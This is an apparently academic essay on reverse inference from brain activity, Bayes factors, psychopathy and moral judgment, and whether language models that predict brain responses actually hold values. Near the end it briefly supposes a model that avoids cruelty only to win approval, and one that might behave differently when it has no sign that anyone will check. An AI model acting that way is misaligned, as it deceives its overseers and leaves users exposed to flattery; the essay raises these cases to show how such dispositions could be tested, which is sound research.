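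In this example, a positive *T* would not show that a model connects the belief to the decision to serve peanuts. Scenarios 1 and 3 both contain "allergic", and scenarios 2 and 4 both contain "can eat", so a model that registered only these words would also produce a positive *T*. The test could also miss a real effect in the brain. Koster-Hale and colleagues found no difference at the right temporo-parietal junction between failed attempts and neutral acts. If a region gives the same response to scenarios 3 and 4, then *s*<sub>13</sub> equals *s*<sub>14</sub> and *s*<sub>24</sub> equals *s*<sub>23</sub>, so *T* is zero even if the region clearly separates successful from accidental harm.

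Adding a second subject solves the latter problem. In one scenario from Wasserman and colleagues, you lend a classmate a bicycle, either knowing or not knowing that its brakes are broken. Researchers could compare the intended peanut harm with the intended bicycle harm, and the accidental peanut harm with the accidental bicycle harm. The two harms in each of these pairs should be more alike than in pairs that combine an intended harm with an accidental one. Every pair involves peanuts, a bicycle and a harmful act, so neither the subject nor the presence of harm can explain the difference. With 12 intended and 12 accidental harms on different subjects, there would be 132 pairs with the same intention and 144 with different ones.

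The stories would also have to express knowledge in different ways, because a phrase such as "did not realize" might otherwise make all the accidents look alike. Researchers could add stories in which someone knows or doesn't know a harmless fact, such as that a museum is closed. If the model and the brain region separated these stories as strongly as the ones about harm, they would probably be responding to knowledge in general and not to intended harm.

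In the study by Wasserman and colleagues, participants rated intended physical harms as much more wrong than accidental ones, with averages of 3.67 and 1.70 out of 4. The two versions of a story differed in only one sentence, though, so an embedding of the whole text may barely change. Researchers could make the difference easier to detect by taking the model's activations at the end of the story, after the sentence that reveals what the person knew. They would probably also need to average the brain data over several stories of each kind before comparing patterns, since the analysis of single stories did not detect intention.

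## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region

Karpov and colleagues took the locations of their "moral" and "theory of mind" regions from Neurosynth, a database that links the words in thousands of published articles to the brain coordinates reported in those articles. The labels therefore describe what participants in earlier studies were probably doing when the regions became active. They don't establish that a region does the same thing in someone who reads about a cousin with a peanut allergy.

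Neuroscientists call inferring a mental process from an active brain region *reverse inference*. Most experiments run in the forward direction. People do something that requires a process, such as judging an act, and researchers see which regions respond. An encoding model also runs forward, because it predicts the response from a story or picture. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* points out that standard forward analyses give no evidence that activity in a region is specific to one process.

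### Bayes' rule

Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) is the classic analysis of reverse inference. One of his examples is a study of an economic game in which people could punish players who had cheated them. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when they did, and the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another study, the striatum of rats was more active when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding. Both groups inferred reward from an active striatum because reward had activated the striatum in earlier studies.

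This argument is not logically valid, just as a wet street does not prove that it has rained. It would be valid only if nothing except reward activated the striatum. Poldrack argues that an active region can still be evidence, and that Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let *X* be the process and *A* activity in the region:

$$P(X\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(A\mid X)\,P(X)+P(A\mid \text{not }X)\,P(\text{not }X)}$$

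Suppose a region is active in 80 percent of the tasks that use a process and in 40 percent of those that do not. If the process had a 50 percent probability before the scan, activity in the region raises it to 67 percent. If the process had a 20 percent probability, the activity raises it only to 33 percent. The strength of the inference depends less on how reliably the region responds to the process than on how rarely it responds to anything else. The activity multiplies the odds of the process by the ratio of the two activation rates, here 2, which is called the *Bayes factor*. If the region were active in 80 percent of tasks whether or not they used the process, the ratio would be 1 and the activity would not change the probability.

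The probability before the scan, or *prior*, depends on what the person is doing. Someone listening to Hixson will probably think about other people's minds at some point, so the prior might be 90 percent, and activity in the example region would raise the probability to 95 percent. The conclusion is then fairly safe, but almost entirely because we know the story. We also can't learn from it what a voxel responds to from moment to moment, which an encoding model has to predict.

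Poldrack tested the well-known link between Broca's area and language using BrainMap, a database with 3,222 comparisons from published scanning studies. Activity in a 20-millimeter cube in Broca's area was reported in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5 percent). The ratio of these rates, the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. By a common convention, that is weak evidence, while 3 to 10 is moderate and anything above 10 is strong. If the probability of language processing were 50 percent beforehand, finding activity in Broca's area would raise it to 69 percent.

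The factor also depends on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a 4-millimeter cube at the same place and 1.7 for a 40-millimeter cube. Poldrack notes that the area researchers often call Broca's has about the volume of a 28-millimeter cube, so many everyday inferences about it are probably weaker than his main example. The database's categories are also a problem because they are as broad as "language" or "attention". To infer fear, researchers would need to know how often a region responds during fear and how often it responds during other states, including other unpleasant ones.

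### The anterior cingulate and pain

Reverse inference has been a particular problem in studies of the dorsal anterior cingulate, a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere, above the fibers that join the hemispheres. Many papers took activity there as a sign of mental conflict, such as having to name the color of a word that spells a different color. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, later work undermined this inference by showing that effort activates the same area without conflict.

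Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used the Neurosynth database to look for a better account of what this region does. They confirmed that studies of pain, conflict, attention and many other topics report activity there. They then tested which words are more likely to occur in studies that report activity there than in studies that do not. "Pain" had a significant association at seven of eight points along the region, and "conflict" also had one at one of those seven. Terms for deliberate control and for salience, or how much something stands out, had no significant association. They concluded that pain is the best psychological description of what the region does.

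Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed. Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, accepted that the region has a preference for pain, meaning that pain studies report it more often than studies on most other topics do. Selectivity is a much stronger claim, that the region responds to little besides pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared pain mainly with three rival accounts, although the database contains over 3,000 terms. They had also compared z-scores, which measure the strength of evidence for an association and therefore tend to be larger for topics with many studies. When Yarkoni ranked terms by estimated probability instead, "pain" usually no longer came first. At one location, "experiencing" came first with 86 percent, ahead of "pain" with 82 and "empathic" with 81. At another, "happy faces" was among the top three.

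Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had not meant to compare effect sizes. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni answered that a z-score above 12 does not show whether the probability of pain, given activity in the region, is closer to 95 percent or 25 percent.

In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas, Poldrack, Yarkoni and colleagues estimated how likely pain is when a particular brain region is active. They took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be pain-selective, and read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 millimeters of it. Only 12 percent of the studies were about pain, while half were about cognition and 20 percent were about social or emotional processes.

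Most of the gap between 82 and 12 percent comes from the prior. Neurosynth calculates its probabilities as if half of all studies were about the term in question. In the database that Lieberman and Eisenberger used, only about 4 percent of studies (410 of 10,903) counted as pain studies. An increase from 4 to 12 percent multiplies the odds of pain by about 3.5. The same factor would raise a prior of 50 percent to about 78 percent, close to Neurosynth's 82 percent. The calculation is rough, because Neurosynth classifies studies by the words they contain, while Wager and colleagues classified them by reading them.

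The anterior cingulate's Bayes factor of 3.5 for pain is higher than that of Broca's area for language, so Lieberman and Eisenberger had found a real preference. But the prior probability of pain depends on the person's situation. Pain is already very likely for someone with a hot plate on their arm, while for someone listening to a podcast it is improbable and remains so even if the anterior cingulate is active. Wager and colleagues also doubt that one word can describe a region with about 550 million neurons, only a small minority of which respond to pain.

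### The temporo-parietal junction and the amygdala

The right temporo-parietal junction responds reliably to the belief stories, so the case that it has a single function is stronger. But it also responds when something unexpected makes people shift their attention, such as when a target appears on the opposite side of the screen from a cue. In 2008, Jason Mitchell reported that the region researchers locate with the belief stories also responds in this attention task. A year later, Saxe and her colleagues reported that the two tasks activate neighboring but separate areas. If they are right, researchers can tell thinking about beliefs from shifting attention by locating the activity precisely, but not from an anatomical label that covers the whole junction.

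This affects the story studies because a region involved in attention could also respond to the plot turns that reveal a character's mistake. Content about people could have a similar effect even when it doesn't describe their beliefs. *The “social brain” is highly sensitive* argues that the regions researchers associate with social thinking respond to the mere presence of social information.

Jang and Kragel cite summaries of many studies in which the amygdala, popularly associated with fear, responds to threat, reward, valence and salience. Some researchers think its general job is to detect events that matter to the animal. It even appears in the Neurosynth map for "pain". Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes this partly to authors who use the word for emotional pain, but probably more to physical pain being unpleasant and hard to ignore. A snake, a winning lottery ticket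 and a stranger crying could all activate the amygdala, though only the snake usually makes people afraid for themselves.

Insula activity is similarly hard to interpret. In 2011, *The New York Times* printed an article claiming, on the basis of insula activity, that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected in a letter that insula activity could reflect several processes, and that in studies of decision making it accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones.

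### Feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain

A region can also be active because someone understands another person's feeling without having it. Krishnan et al., in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, tested whether the brain handles one's own pain and another person's pain in the same way. They applied painful heat to the forearms and feet of 28 people. In other trials, they showed the same people pictures of injuries to strangers' hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. On average, the participants' ratings were as high for the pictures as for the heat.

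To measure felt pain, the researchers used a pattern of weights across the whole brain that an earlier study had developed to predict how much something hurts. Its response rose with the temperature but not with the severity of the injuries in the pictures. They then trained a second pattern on the ratings of the pictures. Its response rose with the severity of the injuries in people it had not been trained on, and it did not respond to the heat. The two sets of weights were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. The pattern for felt pain relied on the anterior cingulate and the insula, among other regions, while the one for observed pain included the amygdala, the temporo-parietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

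The experiment compares heat with pictures, so some of the difference must come from the senses involved. Krishnan et al. retrained the second pattern without the occipital cortex, which does most early visual processing, and got much the same result. General unpleasantness doesn't explain it well either. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* tested similar patterns for observed pain on other upsetting pictures. The patterns distinguished these from neutral pictures only 58 and 61 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

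Krishnan et al. also cite evidence that the part of the anterior cingulate that supposedly codes pain can respond in people born unable to feel it. So activity in the amygdala or temporo-parietal junction of Hixson's listeners during the scene with the barefoot stranger may come from working out that the woman is distressed, and doesn't show that they share her distress.

### Emotion in moral dilemmas

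Reverse inference was influential early in research on moral judgment. In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people who were considering moral dilemmas. In "personal" dilemmas, the harm is direct, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others, and in "impersonal" ones it is more remote. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate and angular gyrus differed between the two types, and Greene and colleagues inferred that personal dilemmas engage emotion more. The result became a foundation of the dual-process theory, which holds that emotion tends to drive the refusal to harm one person for the sake of several, while deliberate reasoning drives the willingness to do so.

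All three regions also respond in studies of how people think about other minds. A dilemma in which you push a man with your own hands probably makes readers think more about the victim, so the brain activity could reflect that instead of an emotional reaction.

According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, the philosopher Colin Klein argued that the regions in question take part in many processes, so their activity is a very weak test of a theory that divides moral judgment into emotion and reasoning. The paper also notes that supporters of the theory had acknowledged that no brain area is devoted specifically to moral judgment.

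Poldrack was more sympathetic to Greene and colleagues because they also had evidence from response times. In personal dilemmas, people took longer to call the harmful act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and in impersonal dilemmas they took longer to call it inappropriate. Greene and colleagues proposed that people have to overcome an emotional reaction before they can approve of a personal harm. To the extent that this explanation is plausible, it raises the prior probability that emotion was involved, so the same scan supports a stronger conclusion.

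Selim Berker, another philosopher, also criticized the response-time evidence in his 2009 article *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. Some of the personal dilemmas describe killings that almost everyone rejects at once, and these quick refusals can produce the difference in the averages even if nobody is overcoming an emotion. Some philosophers had used the scans to discredit the refusal to push the man. Berker's main argument is that even if the scans did show emotion, this conclusion would still require a premise about which features of a situation matter morally, and a scan cannot supply that premise.

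### Evidence that supports stronger inferences

These critics need not reject reverse inference altogether. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls a blanket rejection unwarranted and too pessimistic, and researchers have found several ways to improve on the informal argument.

Researchers can estimate from the literature how selectively a region responds to a mental process. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, which was built partly for this purpose. Unlike a list of regions active in "moral" studies, its reverse-inference maps account for some regions being active in nearly every kind of study. According to Neurosynth, the method works reasonably well for broad topics such as language or emotion but will fail for many individual studies. The maps also rely on the words in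 articles, which are an imperfect stand-in for mental processes. A region linked to "moral" is reported more often in articles that contain the word, but those articles also describe people, intentions and injuries, so the activity may reflect those instead.

Another way to infer the process is to use the pattern of activity across many voxels, since two processes can activate the same region in different ways. Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, scanned 60 people as they felt painful heat or looked at photographs of a former partner. Both experiences activate the dorsal anterior cingulate, and this overlap had encouraged the idea that rejection literally hurts. But the patterns for pain and rejection within the region were uncorrelated.

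Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, developed a pattern of brain activity that predicts how bad upsetting pictures make people feel. In a separate test group of 61 people, it distinguished high from low negative emotion with 93.5 percent accuracy, and it did not respond to physical pain. No single brain system was necessary or sufficient for the prediction, and activity in the amygdala or insula could not replace the pattern. It therefore seems possible to detect negative emotion from a brain scan, but not by checking whether the amygdala is active.

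How much a pattern improves the inference depends on its accuracy in studies that were not used to build it. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* tested the pattern for felt pain on 18 studies, six of pain and twelve of mental control or negative emotion. The pattern identified 73 percent of the pain cases and correctly rejected 92 percent of the others, so its Bayes factor is 0.73 divided by 0.08, or about 9. The table compares this with the earlier examples.

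| Evidence | Bayes factor | Probability if the prior is 20% | Probability if the prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented region, active in 80% and 40% of tasks | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Broca's area, for language | 2.3 | 36% | 69% |
| A point in the anterior cingulate, for pain | about 3.5 | 47% | 78% |
| Whole-brain pattern, for felt pain | about 9 | 70% | 90% |

The last row applies only to the alternatives that the researchers tested. Itching or nausea might also activate the pattern, which would lower the factor. Many decoders have been tested much more narrowly. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* warned that little evidence showed that patterns from typical decoding studies work with new scanners, tasks and groups of people. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* therefore trains decoders on many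 studies, so that a pattern cannot succeed merely by recognizing the task of one experiment.

The remaining option is to use a task to locate the region in each person, as researchers do for theory of mind with the belief and photograph stories. One advantage is that the region can be smaller, and Poldrack found with his cubes that smaller regions tend to be more selective. Researchers would still need controls for surprise and for the presence of people, because the region's activity during a podcast could rise for reasons other than thinking about a belief.

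### From the region to the model

Inferring a mental process from an active brain region is already hard when the conclusion is about the person in the scanner. A conclusion about a language model requires a second inference. Suppose a model's features predict amygdala activity while people listen to a frightening story, and someone concludes that the model has fear. They must first infer from the amygdala activity that the listeners are afraid, and then infer from the successful prediction that the model has fear too.

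Amygdala activity is weak evidence that listeners are afraid, because they may instead be interested, or may understand that the character is afraid. For better evidence, instead of testing whether a model predicts the average activity of the amygdala, researchers could test whether it predicts the strength of the brain pattern that Chang and colleagues developed, which tracks reported negative emotion. They could also ask the listeners what they felt.

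The second inference would remain doubtful even if the listeners were certainly afraid. We can apply Bayes' rule again, with the model's fear as the hypothesis and its success at predicting amygdala activity as the evidence. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often a system without fear would succeed. Horikawa and colleagues predicted amygdala activity from a table of other people's emotion ratings, which cannot feel fear. Jang and Kragel did it, though only weakly, with a network that sorts images into emotion categories. Most systems that carry information about which scenes frighten people would probably predict amygdala activity too.

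Suppose that 95 percent of models with fear and 90 percent of models without it would predict the amygdala better than chance. These numbers are invented, but the second should clearly be high. The Bayes factor is 1.06, so successful prediction would raise a 5 percent prior probability that the model has fear to 5.3 percent. A higher brain score would make little difference, because a system without fear can also carry more detailed information about frightening scenes.

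The macaque experiment, in which caption embeddings predicted the animals' visual responses, also shows that good prediction is not enough to infer that a model shares a process with the brain. If it were, we could also infer the brain's processes from the model's, and would have to conclude that the monkeys were processing English sentences.

A defender of the inference could reply that the model and the region might share a computation, and that the computation matters more than the material that performs it. A fit that survives strong controls for word meaning, surprise and the presence of people would be slight evidence of a shared computation, but we would still need to know which one. It could be an estimate of how threatening a situation is for the person in it. A listener makes such an estimate when she understands that the stranger in Hixson's story is frightened, even if she feels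 safe herself. A model that shared this computation would have an estimate of the stranger's fear, and the listener's amygdala could respond in the same way whether or not she was afraid.

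## Representing a value and holding it

An accurate estimate of how frightened the stranger in Hixson's story is doesn't determine how someone will use it. Such estimates can help a nurse calm a patient or a mugger choose a victim.

Representing a value means carrying information about what is good, bad, felt or wanted in a form that something can use. The model's later layers may use this information, or the model may never use it and only an outside regression may read it out. Holding a value means that it governs one's choices. Someone who holds honesty as a value tells the truth in situations she has never met, and usually does so even when a lie would benefit her more.

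A man who often cooks for a vegetarian friend may know that she refuses gelatin and Parmesan as well as steak. He might predict her verdict on a new recipe better than some vegetarians could. When she comes to dinner, he follows her value because he wants to be a good host, but when she is away he eats steak. He represents the value in detail but doesn't hold it, and anyone who saw only the dinners with his friend would wrongly think he did.

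### Direction of fit

Philosophers often describe the difference between believing and wanting as a difference in *direction of fit*, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) credits to Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so contrary facts count against it, whereas a desire is supposed to make the world fit it, so a person can reasonably keep a desire that the world does not satisfy.

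In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective writes butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list. Comparing the words on the two lists can't show which is the shopper's. A brain score has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on how the model uses its information.

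Training a language model to predict text makes its information like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, which is meant to match the facts. When the next word differs from the prediction, training adjusts the model to fit the text. Developers usually train a model further to produce some kinds of answer and avoid others, and this may make part of the information more like a shopping list, which guides what the shopper buys. Whether this has happened for a particular value has to be judged from the model's behavior.

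Many philosophers accept the Humean theory of motivation, on which a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. One of the main arguments for it, the argument from direction of fit, is that a state that was both a belief and a desire would have to give way to contrary facts and also persist in spite of them, which seems incoherent. Anti-Humeans such as John McDowell and Thomas Nagel think that a moral belief can motivate by itself. Margaret Little replies that the two directions of fit can concern different things. A good person's state of mind can be both a belief that suffering ought to be relieved and a desire that someone relieve it.

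If anti-Humeans are right that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, then representing a value and holding it are more closely connected than they seem, because a system that really believed cruelty to be wrong would have some motive to avoid it. But a model can also sort acts correctly by believing that people consider cruelty wrong. Even anti-Humeans don't think this belief motivates by itself. An anthropologist, for example, can hold it about a taboo she finds pointless. Both beliefs group the same acts together, so it would be hard to tell them apart by comparing the model with brain activity.

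### The amoralist

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there could be an *amoralist*, a clear-headed person who makes moral judgments and is entirely unmoved by them. Motivational internalists think there couldn't, since nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least a little motivated to do it. Michael Smith defends a version of this view that applies only to practically rational people, which allows for depression and weakness of will. He argues that it explains why motivation so reliably follows changes in moral judgment. If someone who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting.

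David Brink, an externalist, thinks the link between moral judgment and motivation depends on people's psychology. Most people feel sympathy and so have some desire to do what they think morality requires, but someone without sympathy could make the same judgments and not care. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and depressed people in connection with the everyday examples externalists use.

Internalists have to explain away the person who seems to be an amoralist. R. M. Hare did so by saying that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. A criminal hoping for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call that kind of thing wrong. The explanation also fits a language model that answers questions about right and wrong. The model learned the word "wrong" from how people use it, so its answer may only report which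 acts people condemn. Further training could change this, but a correct answer doesn't show that it has.

Brink and Smith agree that a system can sort acts correctly and still be indifferent, so showing that a system represents a value doesn't show that it holds the value. They disagree only about whether an indifferent system can make genuine moral judgments, which Brink accepts and Smith denies.

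The philosopher Shankar defends Smith by distinguishing being motivated from acting on the motivation, since internalism requires only the first. A man who steals may have felt some reluctance but wanted the money more. Holding a value takes more than that reluctance, because the value has to outweigh competing desires reasonably often. Motivation can also fade while the representation of the value stays intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who works for the sick and poor for 20 years, decides that she has done enough, and loses the motivation, although she understands the duty as she did before and still judges that she ought to continue.

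### Psychopathy and moral judgment

People with psychopathy lack remorse and empathy, and they are more likely than others to lie, manipulate and commit crimes. If they were also bad at telling right from wrong, representing a value and holding it would seem to go together in humans. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested whether they are, using 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and 35 men without convictions. The psychopathic men had scored at least 26 on a standard clinical checklist. A stress test raised cortisol, a stress hormone, in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic men.

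The men read 21 of the dilemmas that Greene and colleagues had used, seven with impersonal harm and 14 with direct, personal harm. All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly (*P* = 0.81). The men also filled in a questionnaire about how important it is to do things such as keep promises and not steal. The psychopathic men scored 276 on average, compared with 290 for the other offenders and 286 for the men without convictions, and these differences were not significant either.

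Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know what is right and wrong but don't care. However, the dilemmas ended with the question "Would you X?", which is about what a person would do, so the evidence about knowledge comes mainly from the questionnaire, whose questions are easy to answer in a socially acceptable way. The groups were also small, and a comparison of 14 men with 35 has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The psychopathic men were the most willing to accept the harm in eight of the 11 dilemmas in which it would benefit others, and in four of these the gap was 20 to 40 percent.

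Studies with other methods generally find small differences or none. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that recent studies that asked directly about right and wrong had not shown consistent deficits. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with atypical answers to moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning. The first correlation corresponds to a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation, which a study with groups as small as those of Cima and colleagues would detect only about one time in six. Their null result is therefore compatible with a real but small difference.

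Even the small difference may not reflect a failure to understand morality, because Marshall and colleagues coded an answer as atypical if it favored sacrificing one person to save several, a choice that many moral philosophers defend. Squaring the correlations shows that the answers account for only 1 to 3 percent of the variation in psychopathy, so knowing how someone answers moral questions in a laboratory gives almost no information about whether they are callous.

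In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 French students ten moral dilemmas and asked, for each one, whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The effect came from the emotional and interpersonal traits, such as callousness. Students who scored ten points higher on these traits had about 50 percent higher odds of choosing the sacrifice.

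We would expect this pattern if judgment and choice can vary separately, but the evidence is modest. The participants were students, 91 of them women, and their psychopathy scores came from a self-report questionnaire. The overall effect on choice was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Tassy and colleagues analyzed the two questions separately, so the effect could be significant for one and not the other even if it was about the same size in both. They also suggest that Cima and colleagues found no difference because that study used moral judgments, but the offenders in it had answered a question about what they would do.

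### The case for impaired moral knowledge

Some researchers think that psychopathy damages moral knowledge itself. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that even three-year-olds distinguish talking in class, which is fine if the teacher allows it, from hitting, which is wrong whatever the teacher says. The researchers' main evidence comes from studies of this distinction by the psychologist James Blair, in which a small group of psychopaths tended to treat both kinds of act as wrong regardless of permission. Blair's explanation is that they lack empathy, so they don't see that a victim's suffering makes hitting wrong in a different way from talking in class.

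A prisoner who wants to look reformed might also call everything wrong. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), 109 offenders therefore completed a version of the task that forces a choice between the two kinds of act, which leaves less room for this strategy. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The paper concludes that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying their moral knowledge is normal.

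Researchers have continued the dispute with better dilemmas. Ordinary dilemmas can't distinguish people who care a great deal about saving five lives from people who don't mind killing one person to do it, because both would push the man off the bridge. Some researchers instead vary whether a moral norm forbids an act and whether its benefits outweigh its harms, and estimate how strongly each affects a person's answers. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this work, describes a very robust link between psychopathy and weaker sensitivity to moral norms, in both judgments and decisions. Many of the participants were online workers who varied in psychopathic traits, so the finding may not apply to offenders diagnosed with psychopathy.

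*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers another reason the usual dilemmas might miss a deficit. Those dilemmas mainly concern injury and death, which a person can condemn by applying a rule. In the paper's three studies, psychopathic traits impaired judgments about frightening someone but had little effect on judgments about physical harm. If this is right, people may need to respond emotionally to distress to learn fully what is wrong with causing it, so caring and knowing are connected at least for this kind of harm.

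Adina Roskies argues that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, are a counterexample to internalism. They do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral claims resemble other people's, but they often fail to act on them. Emotional pictures and similar stimuli don't produce the usual changes in their skin's electrical conductance, which Roskies takes as a sign that motivation is missing. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that the patients may be motivated after all, or may use moral words only in Hare's inverted commas sense. People who suffer the damage as adults don't usually become violent, which could reflect either some remaining motivation or old habits. Roskies says nobody has yet done the best-designed tests.

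The human evidence shows that a person can sort most acts much as others do and still care very little. This undermines an inference from good sorting to caring, though it doesn't show that caring contributes nothing to moral knowledge. The inference is even less secure for a language model, which can learn how people sort acts from an enormous number of written examples without needing empathy.

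### Readers of a cruel character

In the *Harry Potter* chapter that Aw and Toneva's participants read in the scanner, Draco tricks Harry with a fake duel so that the caretaker will catch him out of bed. To follow the chapter, a reader has to work out what Draco wants and why he would be delighted to see Harry expelled. The reader represents Draco's aim in some detail while hoping it fails.

The scanner records the brain activity of a reader who understands Draco's aim but has no wish to carry it out. If a model's features predicted every repeatable part of her response to that aim, the model would match her in understanding it. That match couldn't show that the model shares the aim, because the reader doesn't share it.

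One objection is that the reader has values of her own, which lead her to disapprove of the trick. Her disapproval presumably affects her brain activity, so a model that predicted all of that activity would predict this effect too. Perhaps the model would then share her disapproval.

But the regression can supply the disapproval itself. Suppose that one of the model's features, *m*, rises whenever the text describes the trick, and that a certain voxel becomes more active in reader A, who dislikes Draco. Reader B can't stand Harry and enjoys the trick, and the same voxel becomes less active in her. Leaving out the noise, the responses at moment *t* are

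$$y^{A}_t=b\,m_t,\qquad y^{B}_t=-b\,m_t$$

Researchers fit the regression separately for each person, so it gives *m* a weight of *b* for reader A and −*b* for reader B and predicts both responses perfectly. The language model is the same in both cases, so if its score with A showed that it disapproves of the trick, its score with B would show that it enjoys the trick. The difference between the two attitudes is in the weights, which come from the readers' brain data. Real readers would differ in more complicated ways, but the regression gets new weights for every voxel and can account for many of these differences too.

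Representational similarity analysis has no weights, but it doesn't help in this example. The difference between the voxel's responses to passages *i* and *j* is

$$|y_i-y_j|=|b|\,|m_i-m_j|$$

for both readers, so a region made up of such voxels would produce the same dissimilarity matrix whether its owner hated the trick or loved it. A researcher could instead fit one set of weights to many readers. This would favor disapproval, but only because most readers of *Harry Potter* side with Harry.

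Some philosophers and psychologists think that we understand other people by simulating their states in ourselves. On this view, the reader in a sense temporarily adopts Draco's aim, and the line between representing a value and holding it is less sharp. But Krishnan et al. found separate brain patterns for felt and observed pain, which is some evidence that people can understand a state without reproducing it. Even if the reader does simulate the aim, it doesn't affect what she does after she puts the book down, so a model that matched the simulation would match something that doesn't govern her choices.

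Researchers could scan people who are acting on their values, for example while they decide whether to keep some money or donate it to famine relief. The recordings would then contain the effects of holding a value, which recordings of people listening to podcasts mostly don't. Predicting these recordings well still wouldn't show that the model holds the value, because a model with good information about how tempting people find each option could predict the responses of generous and selfish participants equally well, with different weights fitted to each.

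### Values as patterns of conduct

The best case against a sharp line between representing a value and holding it comes from philosophers who think that having an attitude consists in a pattern of behavior. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior reliably and in many circumstances by treating it as if it had them. For example, someone playing against a chess computer does well to assume that it wants to protect its queen. Dennett thought it would be a mistake to search the machine for a further desire behind the moves. Eric Schwitzgebel has a related view, that believing something means having roughly the dispositions we associate with people who believe it, including dispositions to act, draw conclusions and have certain feelings.

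The argument is strong when applied to values. We judge whether a friend is kind by what she does over the years, without examining her brain. Suppose that a language model recognizes cruelty in unfamiliar forms, warns people about it without being asked, refuses to help with it even when a user pleads or threatens, and accepts a worse result on its task to avoid it. The model then behaves as a kind person does, and a critic who says that it merely represents kindness has to name what is missing. A warm feeling doesn't seem necessary, since plenty of people do kind things while tired and irritable. Requiring a human brain assumes the conclusion. The model's refusals also depend on its representation of cruelty, and on this view, holding a value consists entirely of putting a representation to the right use.

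Much of this argument is right. Holding a value, understood as a disposition to choose by it, is a pattern of conduct, and nothing mysterious separates it from representing the value. But the argument makes a model's brain score irrelevant, so it can't support an inference from brain activity to values. On this view, a model would hold the value of kindness if it were dependably kind and not if it were cruel, whatever its brain score. Anyone who accepts the argument should look for values in the model's conduct rather than in comparisons with brain scans.

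It is hard to tell whether a model holds a value by watching its behavior, because different dispositions can produce the same conduct for a long time. The host who serves his vegetarian friend lentils would seem to share her values in any test she attends. Similarly, a model might avoid cruelty because it is averse to harm, or because it avoids whatever people are likely to disapprove of. These explanations make different predictions when a harmful act would win approval, as when a user asks for a message that will humiliate his sister and would be pleased to get it. The evidence has to include such cases, as well as cases in which the model has no sign that anyone will check.

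Smith argues that externalists must describe the good person as someone who wants to do the right thing, whatever it happens to be, and helps others only because that turns out to be right. He calls this motive a fetish, because a good person cares about other people directly. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a person can have both the wish to be moral and direct concern for others, and that the wish can even produce a concern that later motivates the person independently. A model that did whatever it represented as right would be useful, but if it learned a mistaken idea of what is right, nothing else would stop it from acting on that idea.

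A model trained only to predict text will continue Draco Malfoy's lines as readily as Harry Potter's, so the values in its output belong to the characters and change with them. A model trained further to answer as one consistent assistant is a better candidate for holding values. Its ability to write Draco's lines on request doesn't rule this out, since novelists also write cruel characters and we judge them by what they do outside their books.

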